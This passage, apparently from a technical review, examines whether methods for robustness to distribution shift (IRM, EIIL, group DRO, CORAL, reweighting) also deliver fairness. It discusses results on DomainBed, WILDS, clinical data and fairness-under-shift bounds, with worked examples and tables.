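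However, this works only if the reference model has learned the shortcut. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong. Shape is then right 95% of the time and colour about 85%, so ordinary training learns shape and does well on the test data. EIIL then treats shape as the shortcut, and its second model learns to avoid it. Creager and colleagues found that EIIL failed when they flipped less than 10% of the labels. Between 10% and 20%, it beat average-loss training but did worse than IRM with the original environments. When they supplied a reference model programmed to use only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level.

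In a later thesis, *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), Creager describes the approach as using ordinary training's tendency to learn spurious features. That tendency is common, but a developer can't tell from the training data alone whether a model has learned the spurious feature (colour) or the reliable one (shape), so someone has to know which one will fail.

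On Waterbirds and CivilComments, Creager and colleagues used group DRO for the last step. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% to 78.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups. On CivilComments it rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8%. But the reference model they selected for CivilComments gave every comment the same label, so the two inferred environments were the toxic and the non-toxic comments. The gain there came from balancing the classes rather than from EIIL discovering hidden groups. Idrissi and colleagues found that balancing the classes works about as well on that dataset.

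### A fairness test, and a warning

To test a setting closer to fairness, Creager and colleagues resampled the Adult census data so that 94% of the men and 6% of the women in the training set had high incomes, and reversed these figures in the test set. A model that predicts from sex alone is 94% accurate on the training set and 6% accurate on the test set. Test accuracy was 31.1% with average-loss training, 61.3% with adversarially reweighted learning and 78.8% with EIIL. EIIL's scores were also better calibrated. In a separate run, IRM with randomly chosen environments was only 17.6% accurate, so the choice of environments matters.

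This is a good way to find out whether a model relies on sex, but it is weak evidence of how the model would perform in use, since no real population reverses like this. Creager and colleagues also chose each method's settings using 20 attempts on the test set, which they acknowledge makes all the results optimistic.

They also warn against a "generalization-first" view of fairness, because much discrimination doesn't come from errors on unseen data. Their example is the choice of what to predict. Suppose a hospital uses the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient is, and one group receives less care for the same illness. A model could predict cost equally well in every environment and still underestimate that group's needs in all of them. No method in the table would detect this, since they all treat the label as correct.

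### When the group is the shortcut

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, treat the protected attribute as a possible shortcut instead of an environment, and arrive at a different fairness condition. Their example is diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. They call this anti-causal because the label (the disease) affects the input (the image), as does the patient's sex. The shifts they consider change how common each sex is among the sick and among the healthy, but not how common the disease is or how X-rays look for patients of a given sex and disease status.

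The fairness condition is separation, which is equalized odds applied to the whole distribution of scores. Let $R_{vy}$ be the model's average loss for patients of sex $v$ and true condition $y$. After a shift to a new population $t$, the overall loss is

$$R_t=\sum_y P(y)\sum_v P_t(v\mid y)\,R_{vy}.$$

Only the shares $P_t(v\mid y)$ can change. Separation makes $R_{vy}$ the same for both sexes at each value of $y$, so changing the shares does not change the overall loss. Makar and D'Amour call this property risk invariance.

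Here are two made-up models for a population in which, as in Makar and D'Amour's training data, 30% of patients have pneumonia, 90% of the sick are women and 90% of the healthy are men. In the reversed mix, 90% of the sick are men and 90% of the healthy are women.

| Error rate | Model using sex | Model satisfying separation |
|---|---|---|
| Sick women | 5% | 20% |
| Sick men | 35% | 20% |
| Healthy women | 40% | 10% |
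| Healthy men | 5% | 10% |
| Everyone, training mix | 8.4% | 13% |
| Everyone, reversed mix | 35.2% | 13% |

Separation sacrifices accuracy on the training mix, as researchers often say fairness does, but it ensures that the model's performance can't deteriorate when the mix changes. A developer who cares only about accuracy after a shift might therefore choose it.

A risk-invariant model has the same loss in every environment, but that loss can be high, as it is for a model that guesses by coin toss. Makar and D'Amour therefore add a second result. The most accurate risk-invariant model is the one that uses only the features affected by the disease, and it satisfies separation. The proof assumes that those features can be recovered from the image without knowing the patient's sex. This kind of assumption is plausible for pneumonia but fails for heart conditions in electrocardiograms, which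 look very different in children and adults.

Like a perfect predictor, this ideal model violates demographic parity whenever disease rates differ. In the training mix above, the model that satisfies separation flags 66% of women and 13% of men.

It also violates sufficiency, because 97% of the women it flags have pneumonia, compared with only 28% of the men it flags. A robustness argument that treats groups as environments leads to sufficiency, while one that treats group membership as a shortcut leads to separation, and the two criteria can't both hold here. Which one is relevant depends on which changes the developer expects, and that can't be determined from the formulas.

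The direction of cause and effect matters as well. Veitch and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, study models whose prediction would stay the same if only an irrelevant attribute of the input had been different. As Makar and D'Amour summarize the results, this implies separation when the label causes the input. In some cases where the input causes the label, the best such model is compatible with demographic parity instead. An example of a task with that causal direction is predicting heart disease from environmental risk factors that differ between groups. Veitch and colleagues caution that a remedy for spurious correlations under one causal structure need not work under another. (*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) extends this line of work to counterfactual fairness, the requirement that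 a person would have received the same prediction as a member of a different group.)

### Enforcing fairness with a robustness method

Makar and D'Amour tested their theory on 21,232 X-ray studies from CheXpert. They removed healthy women from the training data until sex strongly predicted pneumonia, and then varied the mix in six test sets.

One way to enforce separation is to penalize differences between the model's internal representations of men and women, separately among the sick and the healthy. But only 3% of the training examples were men with pneumonia, so a batch of 64 images contained about two of them, and the measured differences were very noisy. The other method, from robustness research, first reweights the data so that sex and disease are unrelated, then penalizes the overall difference between the sexes. A man with pneumonia gets a weight of 6.6, and a woman with pneumonia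 gets 0.38.

The robustness method enforced separation better than the method designed to enforce it. An ordinary network had the highest AUC on the training mix, but its performance fell quickly as the mix changed. The robustness method did worse than the other two on the training mix but better on the mixes that differed most from it.

This is some of the better evidence for the practical claim, because one method improved both a fairness condition and performance under shift. However, the setting was favourable, because Makar and D'Amour created the shift by sampling and changed the mix of patients in exactly the way their theorem allows. At a new hospital, the scanners and the severity of cases might change too. The method also gives rare cells high weights, which they note can make training unstable when the imbalance is extreme.

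### Too few environments

IRM's theoretical guarantee can require many varied training environments. For a linear model, each training environment contributes one equation that the model's coefficients must satisfy. With 100 coefficients and two environments, many solutions remain, and minimizing the ordinary loss selects the most accurate of them, which may well use a shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if the training environments are sufficiently varied and there are more than $d-r+d/r$ of them, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the number of independent combinations the representation keeps. For $d=100$ and $r=10$, that is more than 100 environments.

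They regard this as pessimistic, because two environments were often enough in their experiments. But it is awkward for the fairness reading, where the environments might be two sexes or five ethnic groups and nobody can add more.

For nonlinear models, Arjovsky and colleagues had no such theorem. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that on some nonlinear problems the IRMv1 penalty has several minima, not all of which give an invariant predictor. A developer could therefore train successfully, see a penalty near zero and still have a model that depends on the shortcut. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, likewise found that IRM as people implement it may miss the invariance it is meant to find. (On standard image benchmarks, it has not consistently beaten average-loss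 training either.)

*FAIRM* (Li and Zhang, 2024) replaces the penalty with a filter. It keeps only representations whose average square and average product with the label are the same in every training environment, then chooses the one that predicts best. Li and Zhang prove that if every representation that fails this test in some environment also fails it within the training environments, the model's predictions are unbiased at every score in every environment, including new ones. One condition then gives both multicalibration, a form of fairness, and good worst-case performance on unseen domains. This is the strongest formal link between the two covered here, but developers can't check its main assumption because it concerns unobserved environments.

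The filter can also reject useful features. In the example with three numbers, the average square of $X_1$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so a linear version of the filter discards $X_1$ along with $X_2$ and can only predict a constant. In lending, it could discard income only because incomes vary more in one group than the other, even if income predicts repayment the same way in both.

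Li and Zhang tested their method on handwritten digits surrounded by a frame whose shade was a clue to the label. In the task of telling 1s from 7s, the shade matched the label in 90% of the images in one training environment and 60% in the other. In the hardest test environment, where it matched in only 20%, the error rate was 1.48% for their method, 1.53% for average-loss training and 2.36% for minimizing the largest training loss. For 0s and 6s, the shade matched in 90% of one training environment and 40% of the other, so it predicted opposite labels in the two. Their method then produced a classifier that did not use the frame and had an error rate of 0.98% in all three test environments. The error rate of average-loss training ranged from 0.72% to 1.19%, so even in the hardest environment it misclassified only about two more images per thousand than their method.

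## Tests on domains never seen in training

Suppose a model's average loss is 0.1 at one hospital and 0.2 at another. Its average loss on any mixture of the two hospitals' patients is then at most 0.2. This bound doesn't apply to a third hospital with a different scanner, where the loss could be 0.05 or 2. Group DRO guards against changes in the proportions of known groups, but the third hospital's data is not a mixture of data from the first two.

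A guarantee for the third hospital requires an assumption about how much it differs from the other two. Suppose the losses above are error rates, and the probability of any event at the third hospital is within 0.05 of its probability under some mixture of the other two. Then the error rate there is at most 0.25. But a developer with no data from the third hospital can't check the assumption. Some theoretical work excludes domains that aren't mixtures of the training domains. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) describes an earlier analysis with this restriction and drops it in its own analysis.

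Group DRO could still help with new domains in practice, for instance by stopping a model from relying on patterns specific to the hospital that supplied most of the data. Researchers have tested this on images, text, molecules and patient records.

### Fourteen algorithms on seven image datasets

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) hoped that models without spurious correlations would lead to "fairer, safer, and more reliable machine learning systems". Their experiments measured only accuracy on unseen domains, not fairness or safety.

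In the published version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) compared average-loss training with 13 alternatives, including group DRO and IRM, on DomainBed, a set of seven image datasets. Two of the datasets contain handwritten digits whose colour or rotation varies between domains. The other five contain more varied pictures. For example, the domains in PACS are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and those in Terra Incognita are camera traps in different places. They trained each model on all but one of a dataset's domains and tested it on the one left out. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and test domain, repeated the whole study three times, and trained 58,000 models in all.

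A developer who has no data from the new domain can't use it to choose settings, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing them. The first uses held-out examples from the training domains. The second holds out each training domain in turn, picks the settings that do best on the held-out domains, and retrains on all the training domains. The third uses data from the test domain, which they don't consider a valid way to run a benchmark. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets. CORAL makes the averages of the features and the correlations between them similar in every domain.

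| Data used to choose the settings | Average-loss | Group DRO | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training domains | 66.6% | 64.8% | 65.4% | 67.5% |
| Each training domain hidden in turn | 63.2% | 62.7% | 62.0% | 65.0% |
| Data from the test domain | 68.7% | 67.9% | 66.9% | 69.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no algorithm improved on average-loss training by a statistically significant amount. Their conclusion that none beat it by more than one point isn't quite right, because CORAL led by 1.8 points when they held out each training domain in turn.

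Group DRO and IRM did worse than average-loss training under all three model-selection rules. When models were selected using held-out data from the training domains, most of group DRO's deficit came from DomainNet, a large collection of pictures in several styles. Its accuracy there was 33.3%, compared with 40.9% for average-loss training. Group DRO concentrates on whichever style has the highest loss, and learning to recognize crude drawings may not help much with other styles.

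Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared IRM with average-loss training on Arjovsky and colleagues' coloured digits. When they chose the settings with data from the test domain, IRM reached 67.7% accuracy and average-loss training reached 57.8%. When they used held-out data from the training domains instead, the figures were 52.0% and 51.5%. So IRM could produce a better model, but a developer without data from the test domain wouldn't have known to choose it.

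The near-ties elsewhere are also weak evidence for the alternatives. Many of these methods add a penalty to the average loss, so a search over settings can match average-loss training simply by setting the penalty to zero.

A larger network made more difference than any of the algorithms. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised the accuracy of average-loss training by about 5 points on the five datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried it. (They report 3.7 points, but that average includes the two digit datasets, which used another network throughout.)

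They caution that these negative results hold only for the settings that produced them. They also doubt that some of the tasks make sense, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect a few labelled cartoons instead of training on photographs. They suggest medical images from different hospitals, or self-driving cars in different cities, as better tests.

### Real shifts in WILDS

WILDS, by Koh and colleagues, contains more realistic tasks of this kind. It also distinguishes changes in the proportions of known groups from shifts to new domains, which makes its results especially useful here. The table uses different metrics in different rows, but higher is always better.

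| Task | What changes | Average-loss | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, worst group | Group shares | 56.0 | 70.0 | 66.3 |
| Animals in photographs | New camera traps | 31.0 | 23.9 | 15.1 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | 70.3 | 68.4 | 64.2 |
| Genetic changes in cell images | New laboratory batches | 29.9 | 23.0 | 8.2 |
| Biological activity of molecules | New molecular structures | 27.2 | 22.4 | 15.6 |
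| Wheat heads in field images | New places and times | 51.2 | 47.9 | – |
| Land use, worst region | Later years and region shares | 32.3 | 30.8 | 30.0 |
| Wealth from satellite images | New countries, town or country | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Star ratings of reviews | New reviewers | 53.8 | 53.3 | 52.4 |
| Code completion | New code repositories | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 |

Group DRO gained 14 points on toxic comments, the only task in which just the groups' shares change. It scored lower than average-loss training on the other nine tasks, although some of the differences, such as the one for tumours, are smaller than the variation between runs. One would expect this pattern from the argument about mixtures.

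Koh and colleagues attribute IRM's gain on toxic comments to sampling, not to invariance. Their version of IRM sampled the minority groups more often, a simple balancing method that does well on this dataset even without IRM.

Accuracy did improve when Koh and colleagues replaced some of the training images with images from the test domains. For land use, accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%. For wheat, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 63.3%, on a slightly different test set from the one in the table. The same kind of network could learn to handle the test images, so they weren't simply harder.

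The land-use task also connects new domains to fairness. Koh and colleagues found that accuracy differed between regions only when they tested the model on images from later years, so a developer who checked for regional gaps with data from the training years would have found none.

WILDS contains only datasets on which performance dropped a lot, because Koh and colleagues left out real shifts that did little damage. One of the omitted datasets has a large fairness gap that isn't due to distribution shift. It records stops by the New York police, and the task is to predict whether a pedestrian suspected of having a weapon had one. (Koh and colleagues oppose the stop policy and any machine-learning version of it.) The models did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who weren't a minority in the data but made up more than 90% of the stops. Training a model specifically on these groups didn't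 reduce the gap. Koh and colleagues think the records are noisier for these groups, possibly because of biased policing. If so, neither group DRO nor a method for unseen domains would fix the problem.

### Hospitals in other places

In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared average-loss training with seven alternatives on medical data. Several of them later worked on the fairness study of chest X-rays. To predict deaths among 30,680 intensive-care patients in the United States, they trained on data from the Midwest, West and Northeast and tested on data from the South. For chest X-rays, they trained on two American collections and tested on one from Spain. The table gives AUC at the test site, with settings chosen on held-out data from the training sites.

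| Task | Average-loss | Group DRO | IRM | Trained at the test site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.879 | 0.856 | 0.870 | 0.852 |
| Eight labels on X-rays | 0.862 | 0.856 | 0.857 | 0.894 |
| Pneumonia on X-rays | 0.718 | 0.725 | 0.711 | 0.841 |

In the intensive-care test, a model trained in the other regions did at least as well in the South as one trained there. There was no harmful shift to overcome, so the result isn't evidence for or against any method. On X-rays, performance did drop, and no method consistently did better than average-loss training. The best result for pneumonia was 0.756, from CORAL, well below the 0.841 of a model trained at the test site. Zhang and colleagues point out that a hospital could often train on its own patients instead.

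They also created stronger shifts artificially. In one experiment, they gave the model a false clue, a copy of the true outcome with some entries reversed. They reversed 0%, 10% and 20% in the three training regions, and 90% in the test region. Average-loss training reached an AUC of 0.305, far worse than guessing, while group DRO reached 0.317 and the best alternative 0.400. Without the false clue, average-loss training had reached 0.879.

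The alternatives therefore recovered little of the performance lost because of the clue. Changing the validation data recovered much more. When Zhang and colleagues chose the settings on another set of patients, for whom they had reversed half the entries, average-loss training rose to 0.678 and IRM to 0.733. Group DRO reached 0.677, no better than average-loss training.

Another experiment tested fairness and robustness together. Zhang and colleagues dropped patients from the data until sex strongly predicted death. In one training region, 80% of the men and 5% of the women died, and the other two had a weaker link in the same direction. In the test region, 10% of the men and 50% of the women died. A model that ignored sex should be fairer and more accurate after this shift, so a method that solved either fairness or robustness should have helped with the other.

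None of the methods improved both AUC and the gap in true positive rates. AUC was 0.766 for average-loss training, 0.776 for group DRO and 0.760 for IRM, compared with 0.886 for a model trained in the test region. Few models had a much smaller gap than average-loss training, and those that did had a much lower AUC. When the patients' records included sex, AUC fell to about 0.65 for all three methods and the gaps widened.

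This is among the most direct tests of the practical claim, and the methods failed it. They were at a disadvantage because the environments were regions and nothing in the training penalized differences between men and women. Makar and D'Amour's method, which used sex labels to penalize those differences, did well on a similar artificial shift.

### Why average-loss training was hard to beat

On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on new data from the training domains also tend to be more accurate on unseen domains. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". Where it holds, a developer can prepare for new domains by making the model more accurate overall, for example with a larger network. A method that gives up some ordinary accuracy for robustness is then at an initial disadvantage on unseen domains.

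Some shifts also involve changes that these methods cannot learn from the training domains. Jiashuo Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, found that many real shifts in tabular data change the relation between input and label. Suppose 10% of patients with a certain record have a disease at every training hospital, but 30% do at a new one because its patients differ in some way that the records omit. Average-loss training, group DRO and IRM would all learn the 10% figure, because it is the same at every training hospital, and would underestimate the risk at the new one. Koh and colleagues note that such changes are common in medicine, where clinical procedures and the definitions of labels change over time.

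Researchers had hoped that causes would be more stable than other predictors. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They used published research to classify each feature by its relation to the outcome. For diabetes, with racial groups as the domains, they counted education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. They called obesity "arguably causal" because it raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also add weight.

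In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were more accurate than models that used only causes of the outcome, both in the training domains and in new ones. They also lost no more accuracy between domains than the causal models did. Adding effects of the outcome to the causes improved accuracy in new domains, although the theory treats effects as less stable than causes. IRM and similar methods typically did about as well as ordinary models that used only the causal or arguably causal features.

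The theory behind causal prediction is correct, but it concerns the worst case over arbitrarily large changes to the features. In the previous section's example with three numbers, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $X_2$ is a noisy copy of $Y$. In the environment with $s=20$, the variance of the noise in $X_2$ would have to rise from 1 to about 22 before the causal rule $Y=X_1$ had a smaller error than group DRO's rule. Nastl and Hardt likewise found in simulations that causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift.

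The comparison was harsh on the causal models in some tasks. For predicting deaths in hospital, the causal model had five features and the full model had 7,491, so the experiment tested the amount of information in the features as much as its stability across domains. But the full model still did better when the causal model was given a more generous selection of 1,445 arguably causal features.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the causal features were unstable, because their relation to the outcome changed between domains, while some non-causal features were stable. On this view, the theory's assumptions failed in the experiments, so the results don't show that causal prediction fails when those assumptions hold. Nastl and Hardt had said much the same about the assumptions. Without data from a domain, a developer still can't check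 whether a feature will be stable there.

### Benchmarks without harmful shortcuts

A more serious objection is that the benchmarks tested the wrong thing. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks contain no shift in spurious correlations that would hurt a model relying on them. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures and 90% of the test pictures. The background is still a good clue, and a model that ignores it loses accuracy. If the background matched in only 10% of the test pictures, a model that relied on it would do badly. Salaudeen and colleagues see accuracy on the line as a sign that a benchmark lacks this harmful kind of shift, because relying on a harmful shortcut should raise accuracy in the training domains and lower it in the new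 one.

A benchmark's average can also hide harmful shortcuts. Suppose model A classifies 80% of the pictures from a new domain correctly and model B 85%. On a tenth of those pictures, A might still be right 70% of the time and B only 50%. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) developed a way to search for such subsets and found them in widely used benchmarks. Searching for failures tends to exaggerate them, though the subsets did consist of examples with similar content. Fairness researchers have the same complaint about average accuracy, but here nobody knew the groups in advance.

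In *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Salaudeen objects to the assumption that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accurate results once a model is in use.

The objection is a good reason not to treat DomainBed and WILDS as proof that robust methods are useless, but it doesn't explain all of the failures. The coloured digits and the intensive-care records with the false clue both had a shortcut whose meaning reversed, yet the gains were still small unless researchers used data resembling the test domain to choose the settings.

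### Larger models and contaminated tests

Scores on DomainBed have risen a lot since 2021, and larger pretrained networks are a major reason. Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021) averaged a network's parameters during training and then combined several such networks. With the 50-layer network that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used, the method reached an average accuracy of 68.0%, about 4 points above average-loss training. With a larger pretrained network, it reached 76.6%, or 6 points above average-loss training. Average-loss training therefore gained about 7 points from the larger network.

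Later results are higher still. The best accuracy on HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Domainnet*, a list of published scores, is 65.5%, compared with 40.9% for average-loss training in the original study. That record belongs to a method built on CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and captions from the web. On HyperAI's list for Terra Incognita, the best accuracy is 69.6%, compared with 46.1% for average-loss training.

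With the older kind of pretrained network, average-loss training has remained a strong baseline. Kaai, Hossain and Rambhatla (2025), in *Bringing Equity to Classification*, compared it with other methods on three of DomainBed's datasets and on the tumour slides from WILDS. They focused on classes that occur in only one training domain, such as a rare condition recorded at a single hospital. Existing methods did very badly on these classes, because a model can easily learn to recognise the hospital's style instead of the disease.

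The paper's own method draws on group fairness. It treats classes seen in one domain and classes seen in several as two groups, and is meant to transfer what the model learns about the better-covered group to the other. Accuracy on the single-domain classes was 9.3 points higher on average than with average-loss training, while accuracy on the other classes was modestly lower. The method needs enough classes that occur in several domains. The result gives modest support for using methods from one field in the other, although the groups protected here are image classes, not groups of people.

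The high scores of web-trained models are harder to interpret because the training data may include the test domains. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn of this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, since web-scale datasets cover so many domains. A model like CLIP has very probably trained on cartoons and sketches. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) raises a similar concern about test information leaking into DomainBed's own procedure. It recommends starting from networks pretrained without labels and testing each model on several new domains.

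*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) addresses the problem with a harder test of CLIP, using 33 datasets that vary in how unfamiliar they are to the model. The paper also warns that forcing a pretrained model to ignore all differences between domains could make it forget useful features. It instead trains CLIP to recognize domains better, while keeping domain information separate from the part of the model that classifies.

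If a model's web training data included some cartoons, a test on cartoons is closer to a subpopulation shift than to a new domain, because cartoons are a group that was rare in training and is more common in the test. This may benefit users, since broad training data can cover many domains that would otherwise be new. Web data helps less with a hospital whose scans and records have never been online.

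## Whether a fair model stays fair when the data shift

A model can stay accurate on new data and still stop being fair. Suppose a lender's model approves 90% of applicants who would repay and have a long credit history, but only 50% of those who would repay and have a short one, because a short history contains less evidence. In the training data, half the repayers in each group have long histories, so the true positive rate is 70% in each group and equal opportunity holds.

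The lender then expands to a new region, where only 20% of group B's repayers have long histories. Group B's true positive rate there is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%, 12 points below group A's, which is still 70%. This gap opens even though the model is the same and applicants with a given file repay as often as before. Group DRO doesn't guard against this, because it allows for changes in the shares of A and B but not in the mix of people within B.

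If the shift is limited, so is the damage. Suppose the share of repayers with long histories changes by at most $\delta$ in each group. Each true positive rate then changes by at most $0.4\delta$, because the two approval rates differ by 40 points. In the example, only group B changes, by $\delta=0.3$, which gives the 12 points exactly. The same reasoning works for any inputs:

$$\text{new gap}\ \le\ \text{old gap}+(M-m)(\delta_A+\delta_B).$$

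Here $M$ and $m$ are the model's highest and lowest approval rates for any kind of repayer, and $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the largest changes in the probability of any event among repayers in groups A and B. If the model always approves some kinds of repayer and never approves others, values of 5 percentage points for both $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ could add 10 points to the gap. The lender can't easily measure $\delta_A$ or $\delta_B$ before knowing who repays in the new region.

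Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness Generalization under Covariate and Dependence Shifts Simultaneously*, derive a bound on unfairness in an unseen domain where the style of the inputs and the link between label and group both change. In their illustration, most men in photographs of kitchens aren't cooking, but in artworks most are. Of the 20 earlier works they list, 15 deal with only one kind of shift.

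Their method learns to separate an image's content from its style and from the sensitive attribute. It then generates images with other styles and attributes and trains a model to be fair on those too. *FEED* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar separation to train a model that can adapt quickly to a new domain. Both methods depend on the generated variations resembling the differences between real domains.

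### Reweighting the old data

If the lender has application files from the new region, it can estimate the gap before any new loans come due. Importance weighting counts each old example according to how much more common its inputs are in the new (target) population than in the old (source) one:

$$\mathbb E_{\mathrm{trg}}[f(X,A,Y)]=\mathbb E_{\mathrm{src}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\mathrm{trg}}(X,A)}{p_{\mathrm{src}}(X,A)}\,f(X,A,Y)\right].$$

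Suppose applicants repay equally often regardless of how long their histories are. Group B's applicants with long histories then get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and those with short histories get 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The weighted true positive rate in the old data is 58%, the same as it will be in the new region.

The lender could close the gap by approving 65% of group B's repayers with short histories, which would bring the group's approval rate in the new region back to 70%. But in the old region, this model would approve 77.5% of group B's repayers and 70% of group A's. A model can therefore be fair for one population and unfair for another, so the developer has to specify the population for which it should be fair.

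Importance weighting becomes unstable when a few examples have very large weights. If an input follows a bell curve whose centre moves by $d$ standard deviations, a weighted sample of $n$ examples gives about as much information as $n e^{-d^2}$ unweighted ones. For 1,000 examples, that is about 368 after a shift of one standard deviation, 18 after two, and less than one after three. Fairness estimates lose more reliability than estimates of overall accuracy, because a true positive rate depends only on one group's positive cases. If 20 of the 1,000 examples are people from group B who repay, a shift of one standard deviation leaves the equivalent of about seven.

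Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, point out that the error has a guaranteed bound only if the average weight over the new population is finite. As an example where it is infinite, they give two normal distributions with equal variance and slightly different means. But the average in that case is $e^{d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the means in standard deviations. This is finite, though it grows quickly with $d$. The average becomes infinite if the new population's variance is at least twice the old one's.

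### An opponent that chooses the labels

Rezaei and colleagues propose a form of DRO in which the uncertainty concerns the labels. Covariate shift leaves the relation of label to input fixed, but the developer knows that relation well only where training data are plentiful. They therefore set up a game on the new, unlabelled data. The predictor $P$ gives each person a probability of having label 1, and an imaginary opponent $Q$ chooses label probabilities that make the predictor do as badly as possible:

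$$\min_P\ \max_Q\ \Big\{\mathbb E_{\mathrm{trg},Q}\big[-\log P(Y\mid X,A)\big]+\mu\,\Delta(P,Q)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the predictor's loss if the opponent's labels are correct. $\Delta$ is the difference between the groups' true positive rates under those labels, and $\mu$ sets its weight. Two constraints keep the opponent realistic:

1. On the old data, its labels must reproduce certain observed averages, such as the average of income multiplied by the label.
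2. On the new data, the share of people who belong to a given group and have label 1 must match an estimate. Since nobody knows the true share, the developer first fits the model without the fairness term and uses its predictions.

The developer then searches for the value of $\mu$ at which the gap under the opponent's labels is zero.

Without the fairness term, the solution resembles logistic regression:

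$$\log\frac{P(1\mid x)}{P(0\mid x)}=\frac{p_{\mathrm{src}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{trg}}(x)}\;\theta^{\top}\big(\phi(x,1)-\phi(x,0)\big),$$

where $\phi$ contains the quantities whose averages the opponent must match, and $\theta$ contains the fitted coefficients. The ratio is the importance weight turned upside down. If the rest of the right-hand side is 2, the model predicts 88% for inputs that are equally common in both populations. For inputs that are ten times as common in the new population, it predicts 55%. The model thus becomes cautious in the places where importance weighting would rely on a handful of old examples.

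Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, each with three artificial shifts. It had the smallest average gap in true positive rates in 10 of the 12 cases, and in four of those its error rate also matched or beat the best alternative's. On German credit data, larger shifts widened the gap for methods that had equalized true positive rates only on the old data. On COMPAS, the search set $\mu$ close to zero for the larger shifts, so the fairness term contributed little.

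The experimental design somewhat favored the method, because Rezaei and colleagues created each shift along the direction in which people's data varied most, then estimated the density ratios from that direction and the next. A developer facing a natural shift wouldn't know which directions to use, and the results on one dataset were very sensitive to these estimates. The smallest dataset had only 452 patients, of whom about 180 went into each sample.

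### Dropping the features that change

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, need no data from the new population. The developer instead draws a diagram of causes and effects, marks what could differ between sites, and looks for a set of features $S$ that satisfies two conditions:

1. People with the same values of $S$ have the same chance of label 1 at every site.
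2. People in the same group with the same true label have the same distribution of $S$ at every site. (This version is for equalized odds, and other fairness criteria have their own versions.)

The developer then trains on the old data, using only $S$ and an ordinary fairness constraint. The second condition keeps every group's true and false positive rates the same at every site. In the lending example, length of credit history fails this condition, so the lender would have to leave that feature out.

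In one of their simulations, a model predicts flu from age group, exposure to the virus and body temperature. Sites differ in their patients' ages and in how well they measure temperature, so the method drops temperature to handle the shift. The ordinary model became less accurate as the shift grew. Dropping temperature alone kept accuracy stable but increased the violation of equalized odds, and only adding the fairness constraint reduced it. When the shift was small, dropping temperature reduced accuracy unnecessarily.

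Singh and colleagues prove that, among all classifiers that satisfy the fairness constraint, the resulting classifier has the lowest worst-case error over the populations that meet the two conditions. The theorem holds under some technical assumptions and covers demographic parity, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates. The classifier therefore solves a DRO problem whose uncertainty set comes from a causal diagram instead of a list of groups.

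They also tried to predict acute kidney injury from about 24,000 intensive-care records. They reduced the share of women in the training data from 40% to 25% and deleted the result of one blood test from half of the test records. Their method ignored that blood test and reduced the violation of equalized odds by 47%, while the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.8%. Since they filled in the deleted values with the mean, the experiment partly measures the effect of a crude way of handling missing data.

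The method doesn't work when the site directly affects how common the disease is among otherwise similar patients. For most fairness criteria, the developer also can't test the conditions without labelled data from the new site. If no set of features qualifies, the algorithm returns no classifier, which is better than returning one with a fairness guarantee that doesn't hold.

### When balancing fails

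Balancing the data was hard to beat on the image benchmarks, so it might be an easy way to get both fairness and robustness. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) studied when it works. They balance the label $y$ and an attribute $z$ jointly, for instance by weighting each example by $P(y)P(z)/P(y,z)$. After that, the attribute alone no longer predicts the label.

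They tested this on handwritten digits with a band of coloured noise. The test data had no link between colour and label.

| Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour predicts the label, not balanced | 71.7% | 38.0% | 54 points |
| Same, balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% | 2 points |
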